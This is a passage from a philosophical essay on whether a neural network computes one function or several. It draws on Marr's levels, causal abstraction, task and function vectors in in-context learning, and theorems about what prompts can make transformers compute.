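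Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a similar case, in which a network matches a function with some exceptions. Strictly, they say, the network implements the function with the exceptions built in. But the function without exceptions may still explain more, because it is simpler and may predict better when inputs or training change. A larger system may also treat the odd outputs as errors and correct them.

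The network of Nanda and colleagues provides some evidence for the simpler description. When they replaced its logits with the fitted sum of cosines, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the output that the formula leaves out was making the network slightly worse at addition. This shows that most of the network's behavior comes from a regular structure that can be separated from the irregular remainder. It doesn't prove that the network's function is addition, because the loss already measures the output against addition.

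A network's errors can follow a pattern. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles, which have their weak points in different places, accuracy was 91.4%. We can predict which pairs will go wrong from the description "it adds by the Pizza method", but not from "it adds" alone. A table of the network's outputs would include every error without explaining any. This seems a good reason to put such errors at the algorithmic level and keep addition as the function the network computes, much as we would for a cash register that sometimes drops a carry.

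This reasoning gets weaker as errors become more common. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model, got 60.8% of its multiplication problems right, so its errors are too frequent to treat as minor exceptions. If its wrong answers followed some other rule, such as multiplying the leading digits and guessing the rest, that rule might be the better description. Calling the wrong answers miscomputation also requires a standard for what the network is supposed to compute. The training labels are an obvious candidate for a network that learned only addition, but a language model isn't trained on a single list of right answers.

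### Probabilities, tokens and replies

Whether two networks compute the same function also depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the highest-scoring answer, a Clock network and a Pizza network that both get every sum right compute the same function. If it is the full set of probabilities, they compute different functions, not just the same function by different algorithms, because the Pizza network's confidence depends on the distance between the inputs and the Clock network's doesn't.

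Saying that a network adds modulo 59 doesn't conflict with writing down its logits, since the top answer follows from the probabilities. Both describe the same system, in different detail. This gives the pluralist two true statements about functions. A monist can reply that the coarser one is only a summary of the finer one, but the summary shows that a Clock and a Pizza have something in common, which the finer descriptions leave out.

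Sampling adds chance to a language model's output. If the network gives the correct product, 9716, a probability of 0.92 as a single token, a program that always picks the most probable token will return 9716 every time, while a program that samples at temperature 1 will return something else in about 8% of cases. Those wrong answers come from the sampling rule, because the network computes the same probabilities $p_\theta$ on every run and 9716 is always its highest-scoring answer.

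A whole reply covers more computation than a single forward pass. A Qwen model writes 9716 in four passes, none of which outputs the whole product. Each pass computes something like "the next digit of the product, given the digits so far". The first has to favor "9", and the second has to favor "7" given that "9" is already in the context. If each digit has a 98% chance of being right when the digits before it are correct, the whole number is right about 92% of the time. A model that writes out its working before it answers spreads the calculation over many more passes.

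"Computes $p_\theta$" is therefore true of the network, while "multiplies 347 by 28" may be true only of the network together with the program that samples tokens and feeds them back. The two descriptions would then apply to different systems, as descriptions of the training process and the trained network do, so they wouldn't support pluralism. A pluralist who relies on them has to identify one system that both describe.

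### Causal abstraction

A network's outputs alone often don't show how it gets its answers. In a Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan holds that a computational description is justified by capturing the causal organization behind a capacity. Causal abstraction attempts to specify precisely when a simple model captures that organization. Geiger and colleagues use it to define when a network implements a computation.

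Their example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Let the objects be four binary inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄. The simple model has two intermediate variables. *B*₁ is 1 if *x*₁ = *x*₂, *B*₂ is 1 if *x*₃ = *x*₄, and each is 0 otherwise. The model outputs "alike" if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

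Now take a small network, simplified from the one that Geiger and colleagues present. Writing ReLU(*z*) for the larger of *z* and 0, its first layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

Its output is $y = |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$, which a second layer can compute with two more ReLU units. We read $y = 0$ as "alike" and any other value as "not alike".

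The next step is to map the network's activations to the variables of the simple model. The map sets *B*₁ to 1 when *h*₁ = *h*₂, and *B*₂ to 1 when *h*₃ = *h*₄. It gives the right values on ordinary inputs, but this shows only that the first layer contains the information. To test whether the network uses that information as the model describes, researchers run the network on one input, the base, and partway through replace some of its activations with those from a second input, the source. They then make the corresponding intervention in the simple model and compare the answers.

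| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄ | *B*₁, *B*₂ | Model's answer | Network's *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | alike | 0 |
| Source input 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | alike | 0 |
| Base, with *B*₂ from the source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | not alike | 1 |

In the last run, the simple model combines a first pair that matches with a second pair that doesn't, so it answers "not alike". The network also answers "not alike" when *h*₃ and *h*₄ come from the source, even though it answered "alike" for both of the original inputs. A map that assigned *B*₂ to *h*₃ alone would fail this test. Since *h*₃ is 0 on both inputs, replacing it would change nothing, and the network would still answer "alike".

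The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if the answers match for every such intervention that the map covers. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the simple model, τ the map from the network's states to the model's, and ω the corresponding map between interventions. The requirement is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention *i* in the domain of ω. Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the model. In practice researchers test a sample of interventions and report the percentage that match, the interchange intervention accuracy.

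In trained networks, a variable such as *B*₂ usually corresponds to a direction that cuts across many units, rather than to a separate group of units as it does here. Geiger and his collaborators had earlier trained a network on the same puzzle and found no group of units that matched such a variable, but they did find a match after rotating the coordinates of a layer. Whether a network implements a given model therefore depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed.

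### How many explanations fit one network?

If this test always singled out one explanation, a researcher could hope to read a network's algorithm off its activations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether it does on networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, and another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

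The researchers first tested every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, by deleting the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found about 536 ways on average to assign logic gates to its units that agreed with the activations, or 45,543 in all. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for ways to map each one onto the full network. They found 159 maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

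Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

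These totals overstate how many different algorithms there are, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. A circuit that works in isolation may also contribute little when the whole network runs. Méloux and colleagues say that a stricter use of causal abstraction, one that must account for every part of the network, might help. Still, two different algorithms passed the intervention test in one network, which is a problem for the view that passing it identifies a single algorithm.

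Someone could accept all 45,543 interpretations and still be a monist about the computational level, holding that the network has exactly one computational theory. On every interpretation, the network computes XOR. The interpretations differ in which intermediate gates the network uses and where those gates are, and Marr assigned both questions to the levels below the computational one.

### When any map will do

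*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map may be as complicated as one likes, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, when the interventions use only values that real inputs can produce. Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. The first is that no layer loses any information about the input, and the second is that in every layer some pattern of activations leads to each possible output. A complicated enough map can therefore pair the activations that each input produces with the value the algorithm's variable has on that input, and pair each change in the variable with activations that produce the required output. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right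 order, and that the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. In the puzzle about pairs, small random networks reached over 80%.

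The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't show that the right map could make any network compute anything. The definition also requires the network and algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs as well as under intervention. A random Pythia model can't solve either task, so it fails this requirement. Its perfect score came from interventions, in which the trained map could do the computation. For each network that does solve its task, the theorem gives a huge number of algorithms but only one function. Philosophers have made similar "triviality" arguments about physical systems in general, some of them far more sweeping.

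One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify preferring them. Some networks also seem to store information in ways that no rotation reveals.

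Another response is to ask whether the map works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues treat this kind of generalization as the mark of a good explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contorted map, but they think this usually explains very little because it doesn't help predict what the network will do next. This seems the better response, since it gives a reason to reject contorted maps without assuming how networks store information. It also means that two algorithms could both be acceptable if they predicted new cases equally well.

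### Several functions

A network would support pluralism about computational theories only if it computed several functions, not just if it had several algorithms for one function. A language model that multiplies on some inputs and translates on others may not be an example, because if the prompt is part of the input, multiplication and translation could be parts of one large function.

A network that multiplies modulo 113 is a harder case for the monist. Researchers had found its internal structure much messier than that of a network that adds. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), it looked messy because they had analyzed it with a mathematical tool suited to addition. The structure is simple when analyzed with the corresponding tool for multiplication, which shows that the network multiplies by adding logarithms.

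Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and its logarithm here is the exponent. One can therefore multiply two of these numbers by adding their exponents modulo 112. For example, 9 is 3² and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 729, or 51 modulo 113. A monist will say that multiplication is the function and adding exponents is the algorithm. This is the natural description as long as the token "9" stands for the number nine.

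Suppose instead that each token stands for its exponent, so that "9" means 2, "81" means 4 and "51" means 6. Leaving out zero, the network's table of inputs and outputs is now a table of addition modulo 112. The network hasn't changed, and it makes the same number of errors under both readings. Egan can't set the difference aside as a gloss, because addition and multiplication are mathematical functions, and the theory is supposed to specify which function the network computes. Shagrir makes the same point in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* with a logic gate that computes AND or OR depending on how one labels its voltages.

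The monist can fall back on a description that both readings share. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) does something like this when it describes the network that adds modulo 113 as combining the elements of a group, a mathematical structure that doesn't depend on what its elements are called. Multiplication of the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113 and addition modulo 112 are the same group under different names. But this more abstract description doesn't explain why a network is useful to someone who wants to know 9 × 81 modulo 113. That explanation also needs the convention that "9" stands for nine, which comes from the people who wrote the training data and those who read the output, not from the weights.

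## Does a prompt change what the network computes?

If a base model reads "big → small, early → late, hot →", it will probably continue with "cold". It will probably continue "sea → mer, house → maison, hot →" with "chaud", and "big → Big, early → Early, hot →" with "Hot". The weights and the last word are the same in all three cases, and only the examples differ. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network picks up a task from its context without further training.

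A prompt is part of the network's input, unlike the convention that "9" stands for nine, which is external to a network that does arithmetic. We could say that the network always computes the same function on different inputs, or that the prompt determines which of several functions it computes.

### Two readings

Let *p* be the examples, *x* the word that follows them, and *F*(*p*, *x*) the word to which the network gives the highest probability. A few values of *F*, for a network that makes no mistakes, are:

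| Examples show | hot | day | open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | cold | night | closed |
| French translation | chaud | jour | ouvert |
| Capital letters | Hot | Day | Open |

On the first reading, the whole table is one function of two arguments. On the second, each row is a function of one argument, and the prompt selects the row:

$$F_p(x) = F(p, x)$$

*F* determines every $F_p$, and all the $F_p$ together determine *F*. Logicians call this conversion currying. Both readings fit every fact about the outputs, so no test of outputs alone can favor one.

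Currying can also be applied to any function of two inputs, and to either input. We could read the table by columns and say that the word "hot" selects a function from prompts to words. When a shopkeeper enters 3 into an adding machine and then 4, the 3 selects the function "add three", but few people would say that it changed what the machine computes. The network receives the prompt and query as a single string of tokens, and nothing in the mathematics marks where one ends and the other begins.

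So the second reading needs a reason to prefer rows to columns. One is that each row has its own "why" in Marr's sense. The meanings of English words explain the first row and the vocabulary of French explains the second, but no theory explains the column for "hot". *F* also lacks a simple description that makes the rows unnecessary, the way "add the two numbers" does for the adding machine. The best short description of *F* is probably "do to *x* whatever the examples do", which already refers to tasks.

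The other possible reason is that the network first works out the task, in a form that doesn't depend on the query, and then applies it to the query.

### The universal machine

Computer science has had a similar pair of descriptions since 1936, when Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. Turing showed that one such machine, *U*, can imitate all the others. If its tape holds a coded description ⟨*M*⟩ of some machine *M*, followed by an input *x*, then

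$$U(\langle M \rangle, x) = M(x)$$

If *M* doubles numbers and the input is 21, *U* writes 42. *U* always computes the same universal function, and on this run it also doubles a number.

This is a better case for pluralism than the three prompts for "hot". A network that gives opposites at noon and French translations at one o'clock has different descriptions at different times, which a monist can accept. But "computes *U*" and "doubles" are both true of the same run. The monist's best answer is probably that they are true of different systems, since only *U* together with ⟨*M*⟩ doubles anything. The monist could likewise say that a language model's network computes *F*, while the network together with its prompt translates into French.

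How good this answer is depends on where the task comes from. ⟨*M*⟩ contains the complete procedure for doubling, and *U* only follows it. But two examples of French translation don't contain the word "chaud", so the network has to supply it.

### Looking for the task inside the network

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, write the second reading as a claim about mechanism:

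$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

*T* is the network, *S* the examples and *x* the query. First, $\mathcal{A}$ turns the examples into a list of numbers θ, the task vector. Then *f* uses θ to apply the task to the query, without using the examples again. Any function of two inputs can be curried, but this description of how the network computes its answer could be false. A network might instead compare the query with each example and base its answer on the closest one, and then nothing computed from the examples alone would represent the task.

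To test the claim, Hendel and colleagues ran the network on some examples followed by a dummy query, such as "plum", and recorded the vector of activations at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. This vector can't depend on the real query, which wasn't in the prompt. They then ran the network on only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the activations at the arrow with the recorded vector. If the vector came from the opposites prompt, "hot →" should now yield "cold". Across 18 tasks and several models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples. Without the vector, they reached only 10–20% of that accuracy.

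In another test, the examples showed one task and the vector came from a different one. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt for "-ing" forms, the network gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the network performed the task from the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the task to particular attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "big" might be paired with "late", and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the unshuffled prompts. A head scored well if this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they took the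 ten heads with the best scores across all tasks and added up their average outputs for each task to get that task's function vector.

They then added the vector to the activations at the last token of a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, including the three in our table, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models got right when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

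The vector needs later layers to carry out the task. If finding an opposite only meant adding a fixed vector *v* to a word's vector, then hot + *v* = cold and cold + *v* = hot, so 2*v* = 0 and every word would be its own opposite. Todd and colleagues also found that adding the vector too late in the network has little effect. They compare the vector to a reference to a function in a computer program, which triggers a procedure stored elsewhere.

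These transplants are the kind of intervention that causal abstraction requires. The task is the variable in the simple model, and the answers change roughly as that model predicts. The variable also explains why two prompts with no words in common can lead to the same answers, which outputs alone don't explain. When Hendel and colleagues extracted fifty vectors per task from different examples, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task. The rows into which the table divides *F* therefore correspond to something in the network.

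A monist can accept all these results. On this view, *F* is the function, and "work out the task, then apply it" is the algorithm. The task variable shows that the network is organized by rows, but not that *F* is the wrong description. A pluralist doesn't need to claim that *F* is wrong.

### How far the task variable goes

Later studies have confirmed that these vectors exist and shown that they are more complicated than the first experiments suggested. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) recovers function vectors in GPT-J and Gemma-2-2B but chooses heads differently, by how far their outputs depart from an average. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector may resemble a single condensed example more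 than the name of a function.

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" ought to select the same function as a list of countries and capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt. Adding the instruction vectors when the models had no prompt raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But of the 20 most important attention heads for each kind of prompt, only 7 were the same in the Llama 3.2 3B models and only 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models. The network seems to have no single place where "capital of" is switched on. This is a problem for identifying a function with its vector, but it fits Marr's framework, in which two different mechanisms can select the same function.

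In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles to each other when one comes from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions. In one test, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Adding a vector for opposites taken from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples instead raised the probability of the first syllables of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket.

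Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors mix a concept with a format. This seems right, but it doesn't count against the second reading. The function that takes "salty" to "sweet" is different from the one that takes "salty" to a French word, and a French prompt selects the French one. They also found separate heads that represent the concept more consistently across formats. Vectors built from those heads made "sweet" more likely in all three cases, though their effects were generally smaller when the formats matched.

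For some tasks there may be no compact variable. Li, Campbell and colleagues tested 14 simple tasks on Gemma 3 models in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025). On 12 of them, task vectors improved as the prompt included more examples. On the other two, which involved counting the colors or fruits in a short list, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples. A simple classifier could tell which task the prompt showed from almost any token, but the vectors worked only when taken from certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. A network can thus contain information about its task in places where that information won't make another run perform the task.

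### A prompt as a change of weights

There is a more literal sense in which a prompt might change the network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider one block of a transformer, in which an attention layer feeds a matrix of weights *W*. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for a query on its own, and *a*′ its output when the query follows a prompt. Replacing *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, where

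$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

makes the block produce without the prompt exactly what it originally produced with it. To check this, multiply Δ*W* by *a*. The result is *W*(*a*′ − *a*), so (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*′. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks.

Δ*W* depends on the query as well as the prompt, so the theorem does not show that each prompt turns the network into a different network that computes $F_p$. Suppose a single weight is 2. If the prompt changes the attention output from 1 to 3 for one query, the equivalent new weight is 6. If it changes the output from 2 to 3 for another query, the equivalent weight is 3. The theorem therefore gives a new set of weights for every pair of prompt and query, whereas the second reading needs one function for all queries.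 Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never performs the update, and they try approximating the many updates with a single fixed one. How well one update works for all queries is an empirical question, similar to the one that task vectors address.

### Several tasks at once

A prompt can select more than one row. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once: LLMs can In-Context Learn Multiple Tasks in Superposition*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. One prompt contained 20 sums with answers in numerals and 20 each with answers written out in English, French and Spanish, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22, leaving about 0.02 for all other outputs.

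The network doesn't need training on mixtures to do this. Xiong and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 to copy one character from a string of eight, with examples of only one task in each prompt. When they mixed examples of "copy the second" and "copy the sixth" in equal numbers, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, task vectors from mixed prompts fell between the vectors for the separate tasks. Inserting a weighted average of two vectors made both answers likely but also raised the probability of irrelevant answers, so averaging doesn't fully explain the effect.

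At first sight this is pluralism in a single forward pass. The network adds in numerals and in French at the same time, so two of the functions $F_p$ appear to be correct at once. Xiong and colleagues offer a rough formula for it:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The formula supports the monist's view at least as much. It describes a single function whose output blends what the separate tasks would produce, and an ideal predictor of text would blend them in this way if it couldn't tell which task came next. The objective description explains the blend better than any description that mentions only one task. The blend is also short-lived in practice, because once the sampling program has drawn the first token of an answer, the network usually continues with the task that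 token fits.

### What a suitable prompt can do

The two readings would be in trouble together if prompts could make any network compute anything. Several theorems come surprisingly close to this.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that there is one finite transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ with

$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x)$$

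for every input *x* on which φ is defined. The prompt encodes a program for a simple machine with two tapes, whose instructions include "move left", "write 1" and "jump to instruction *k* if this cell is 1". The transformer carries out the program by writing a record of each step, as a long chain of thought, and a simple procedure then reads the answer off the end. Qiu and colleagues designed the transformer for this purpose and assumed exact arithmetic. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that fixed precision is enough if the context window is long enough.

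A prompt can also make some existing language models apply the rules of a universal computer. In a Lag system, an old model of computation, each step reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. If the string is *abc* and the rule for *ab* gives *d*, the next string is *bcd*. Some Lag systems can simulate a universal Turing machine. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a single system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of such a system. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same with a Llama 4 model and a system of 1,857 rules. The universal computer in these results is the network together with its system prompt and a program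 that stores the string, which can grow without limit.

Lewandowski and colleagues then replaced the trained model with networks with random weights. They trained only a codebook, which translates each symbol of the Lag system into an input for the network and translates the output back. Above a certain size, the random networks also applied all 1,857 rules. Each rule depends on two symbols, but the codebook translates symbols one at a time, so the random network must at least combine them.

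Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, go further still. They consider a transformer with one layer and random weights, and "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers that needn't correspond to any token. For almost any choice of the weights, some soft prompt makes the network approximate any function *g* from a broad class, roughly those that don't change too abruptly. The prompt in effect stores *n* sample points $x_i$ with the values $y_i$ that *g* takes there, and the attention layer computes something close to

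$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / 2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / 2h^2}}$$

This is an average of the stored values, weighted towards nearby points, and *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. More sample points give a better approximation.

If a suitable prompt can make even a random network approximate *g*, then "with the right prompt, this network computes *g*" is true of almost every network and gives very little information about any of them. This worry resembles the one about flexible maps in causal abstraction.

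Some of the theorems are easier to set aside than others. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) builds a special transformer for its universality proof and finds limits for weaker ones. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that such constructions don't capture how pretrained models behave, and *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out that proving a prompt exists doesn't show that anyone could find it in practice. But Hsu and Lai's network isn't specially built, and they give a recipe for the prompt. The better response to their theorem is that *g* comes from the prompt, which contains a table of *g*'s values, while the network supplies a way of averaging them.

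### What short, ordinary prompts can do

The natural reply to the worry is that a description of a network should mention only the tasks that short, ordinary prompts elicit. A count of the possible prompts supports this restriction. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000^1,000, or 10^3,000, functions that assign one of these words to each of them. There are only 10^30 possible ten-word prompts, so prompts of that length can select at most 10^30 functions for a given network. They cannot select nearly all of the remaining functions, and the weights determine which ones they can select. If five pairs of opposites are enough to make a network give the opposite of hundreds of other words, most of the information about opposites must have been in the weights already.

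The universality theorems don't conflict with this count, because in them the prompt can grow with the complexity of the function. Lewandowski and colleagues say of their own result that training adds "programmability", meaning that it makes a suitable prompt easier to find. A person can direct a trained network in English but would need a specially made codebook to direct a random one.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) examines which tasks ordinary tokens can elicit, in a setting simple enough to calculate the ideal prediction. The researchers trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose we want the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20%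 of the time. After a prompt with 199 heads in 998 flips, the ideal probability is exactly 0.2, and one more head raises it only to about 0.201. A long enough prompt therefore makes the network nearly ideal for this task, which was among those it was trained on.

Now suppose the coin is equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. The ideal predictor for this task starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5 and, after ten heads in a row, settles at about 0.8. The network with no prompt also starts at 0.5, but ten heads take it to 11/12, or about 0.92. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails makes its prediction change more slowly, but a long enough run of heads will still push it above 0.8. So no prompt made of ordinary flips makes the network ideal for this task, even though both coins were in the training data. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could improve the networks'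 performance, even when the networks were untrained, but could not overcome this limit, whereas changing the weights could.

The reply has some force because pretraining limits what ordinary prompts can do, and two networks can differ in which tasks such prompts elicit. But it doesn't give a sharp boundary. People now routinely paste whole manuals into prompts, so an ordinary prompt can be long. What counts as short also depends on the language, since a single made-up token could stand for a complicated task if someone had trained the network to treat it that way. The count limits how many tasks short prompts can select, but it gives no special status to prompts in English.

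It may be better to ask how much of the function comes from the prompt and how much from the weights. A short prompt for French translation points to something the network has already learned, so "translates into French" describes the network fairly well. The same could be true of a short prompt that elicits a familiar character. But Llama 4 is unlikely to have learned the 1,857 rules of a particular Lag system in pretraining, so the system prompt has to supply them, and the network contributes the ability to follow rules. In that case *F* is more informative about the network than $F_p$. The universal machine is the extreme case, because it gets the whole procedure from its tape.

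### Processors and brain regions

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem without access to the program. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in several early home computers. The simulated chip ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled its transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game.

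Jonas and Kording think it would be grossly misleading to use the name "Donkey Kong transistor" for a transistor that only Donkey Kong, of the three games tested, needs in order to start. The transistors form parts such as adders, which carry out simple operations for any program, and a game may just happen to need a certain operation when it starts. We would learn little from the result about which transistors a fourth game needs.

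For the chip, the first reading clearly better describes what the hardware contributes, because the chip executes instructions and *Donkey Kong* comes from the cartridge. A language model is more like a console with thousands of games already in its memory. The prompt usually selects a task the model has already learned and occasionally supplies a new one. The warning about transistors still applies to attention heads. Todd and colleagues chose ten heads in GPT-J for their effect across many tasks. Disturbing these heads might well stop the network from giving opposites, but they aren't specific to opposites, because they carry whichever task the examples show.

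Brain regions also take part in many tasks. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson calls this neural reuse, and argued in 2010 that it is normal in the brain. Broca's area, for example, is known for its role in language but is also active when people perform or recognize actions. Anderson distinguished a region's "working", the basic operation it always performs, from its many "uses" in different tasks. His view is close to the first reading, with one fixed function and a changing context.

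The philosopher Daniel Burnston (2016) doubts that such a fixed operation always exists. Researchers long treated a visual area called MT as the brain's motion detector, but its cells also respond to depth, and what they contribute to perception seems to depend on the situation. Burnston therefore holds that an area's function can vary with context. A defender of fixed functions can always reply by currying in reverse, treating the context as one more input to a single larger function. This reply is weak because it works even if the larger function is only a list of what the area does in each context. A language model's weights completely define the larger function, so we know it exists, and the task vectors are evidence that it is better organized than a list.

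## What would make answering questions the network's task?

A network will answer questions when suitably prompted, but a system can do something without having it as its task. A heart thumps as reliably as it pumps blood, but thumping is not its purpose. Egan would call "answers questions" a gloss on the mathematical function the network computes. Anyone who wants to include question answering in the computational theory has to explain how it could become a network's task.

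### Fitting a task

Shagrir and Bechtel take Marr's "what" to be a mathematical function, and his "why" to show that computing this function suits a task set by the environment. Marr's filter for early vision, for example, suits the task of finding the edges of objects because light intensity tends to change sharply there. Shagrir and Bechtel add that scientists often have to discover what the task is, and may revise it as they go. Geneticists set out to explain how genes produce visible traits and ended up explaining how genes produce enzymes.

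Shagrir and Bechtel often describe the fit between system and task as a mathematical structure that the two share. Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, thinks this is too strict, because a task usually has many solutions. For example, Marr's filter misses rounded edges and responds to glare, and modern machine vision tends to use other methods. Rumana proposes that a mechanism fits a task if it satisfies the constraints on doing the task better than chance. Some of these constraints apply to any system that does the task, and others come from the particular system's makeup.

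Rumana's main example is the barn owl. Experimenters play a sound to an owl in a dark room, and the owl succeeds if it turns its gaze to the speaker. A sound from the right reaches the right ear some microseconds before the left, and Rumana sketches a simple device that could use this difference to do the task with two microphones and two motors. The owl is usually accurate to within one or two degrees, but its mechanism has ten working parts, while the device has two kinds of part. Rumana speculates that the owl needs the extra parts because the information has to pass through a small cluster of neurons in a system that also handles the owl's other needs.

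This account is easier to apply to language models than the idea of a shared structure, because no formula relates questions in general to their true answers. Naming the capital of a given country is a task with inputs, possible replies and a standard of correctness. Any system that does it much better than chance needs information that links countries to capitals. A language model also has to produce the name one token at a time.

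But one network can easily fit many tasks, including predicting text, answering questions, multiplying small numbers, and answering as a ten-year-old would. In the owl's case, an experimenter chose the task. Rumana's account explains why the owl succeeds at that task, but it isn't meant to determine which tasks are the owl's own.

### Text, graders and users

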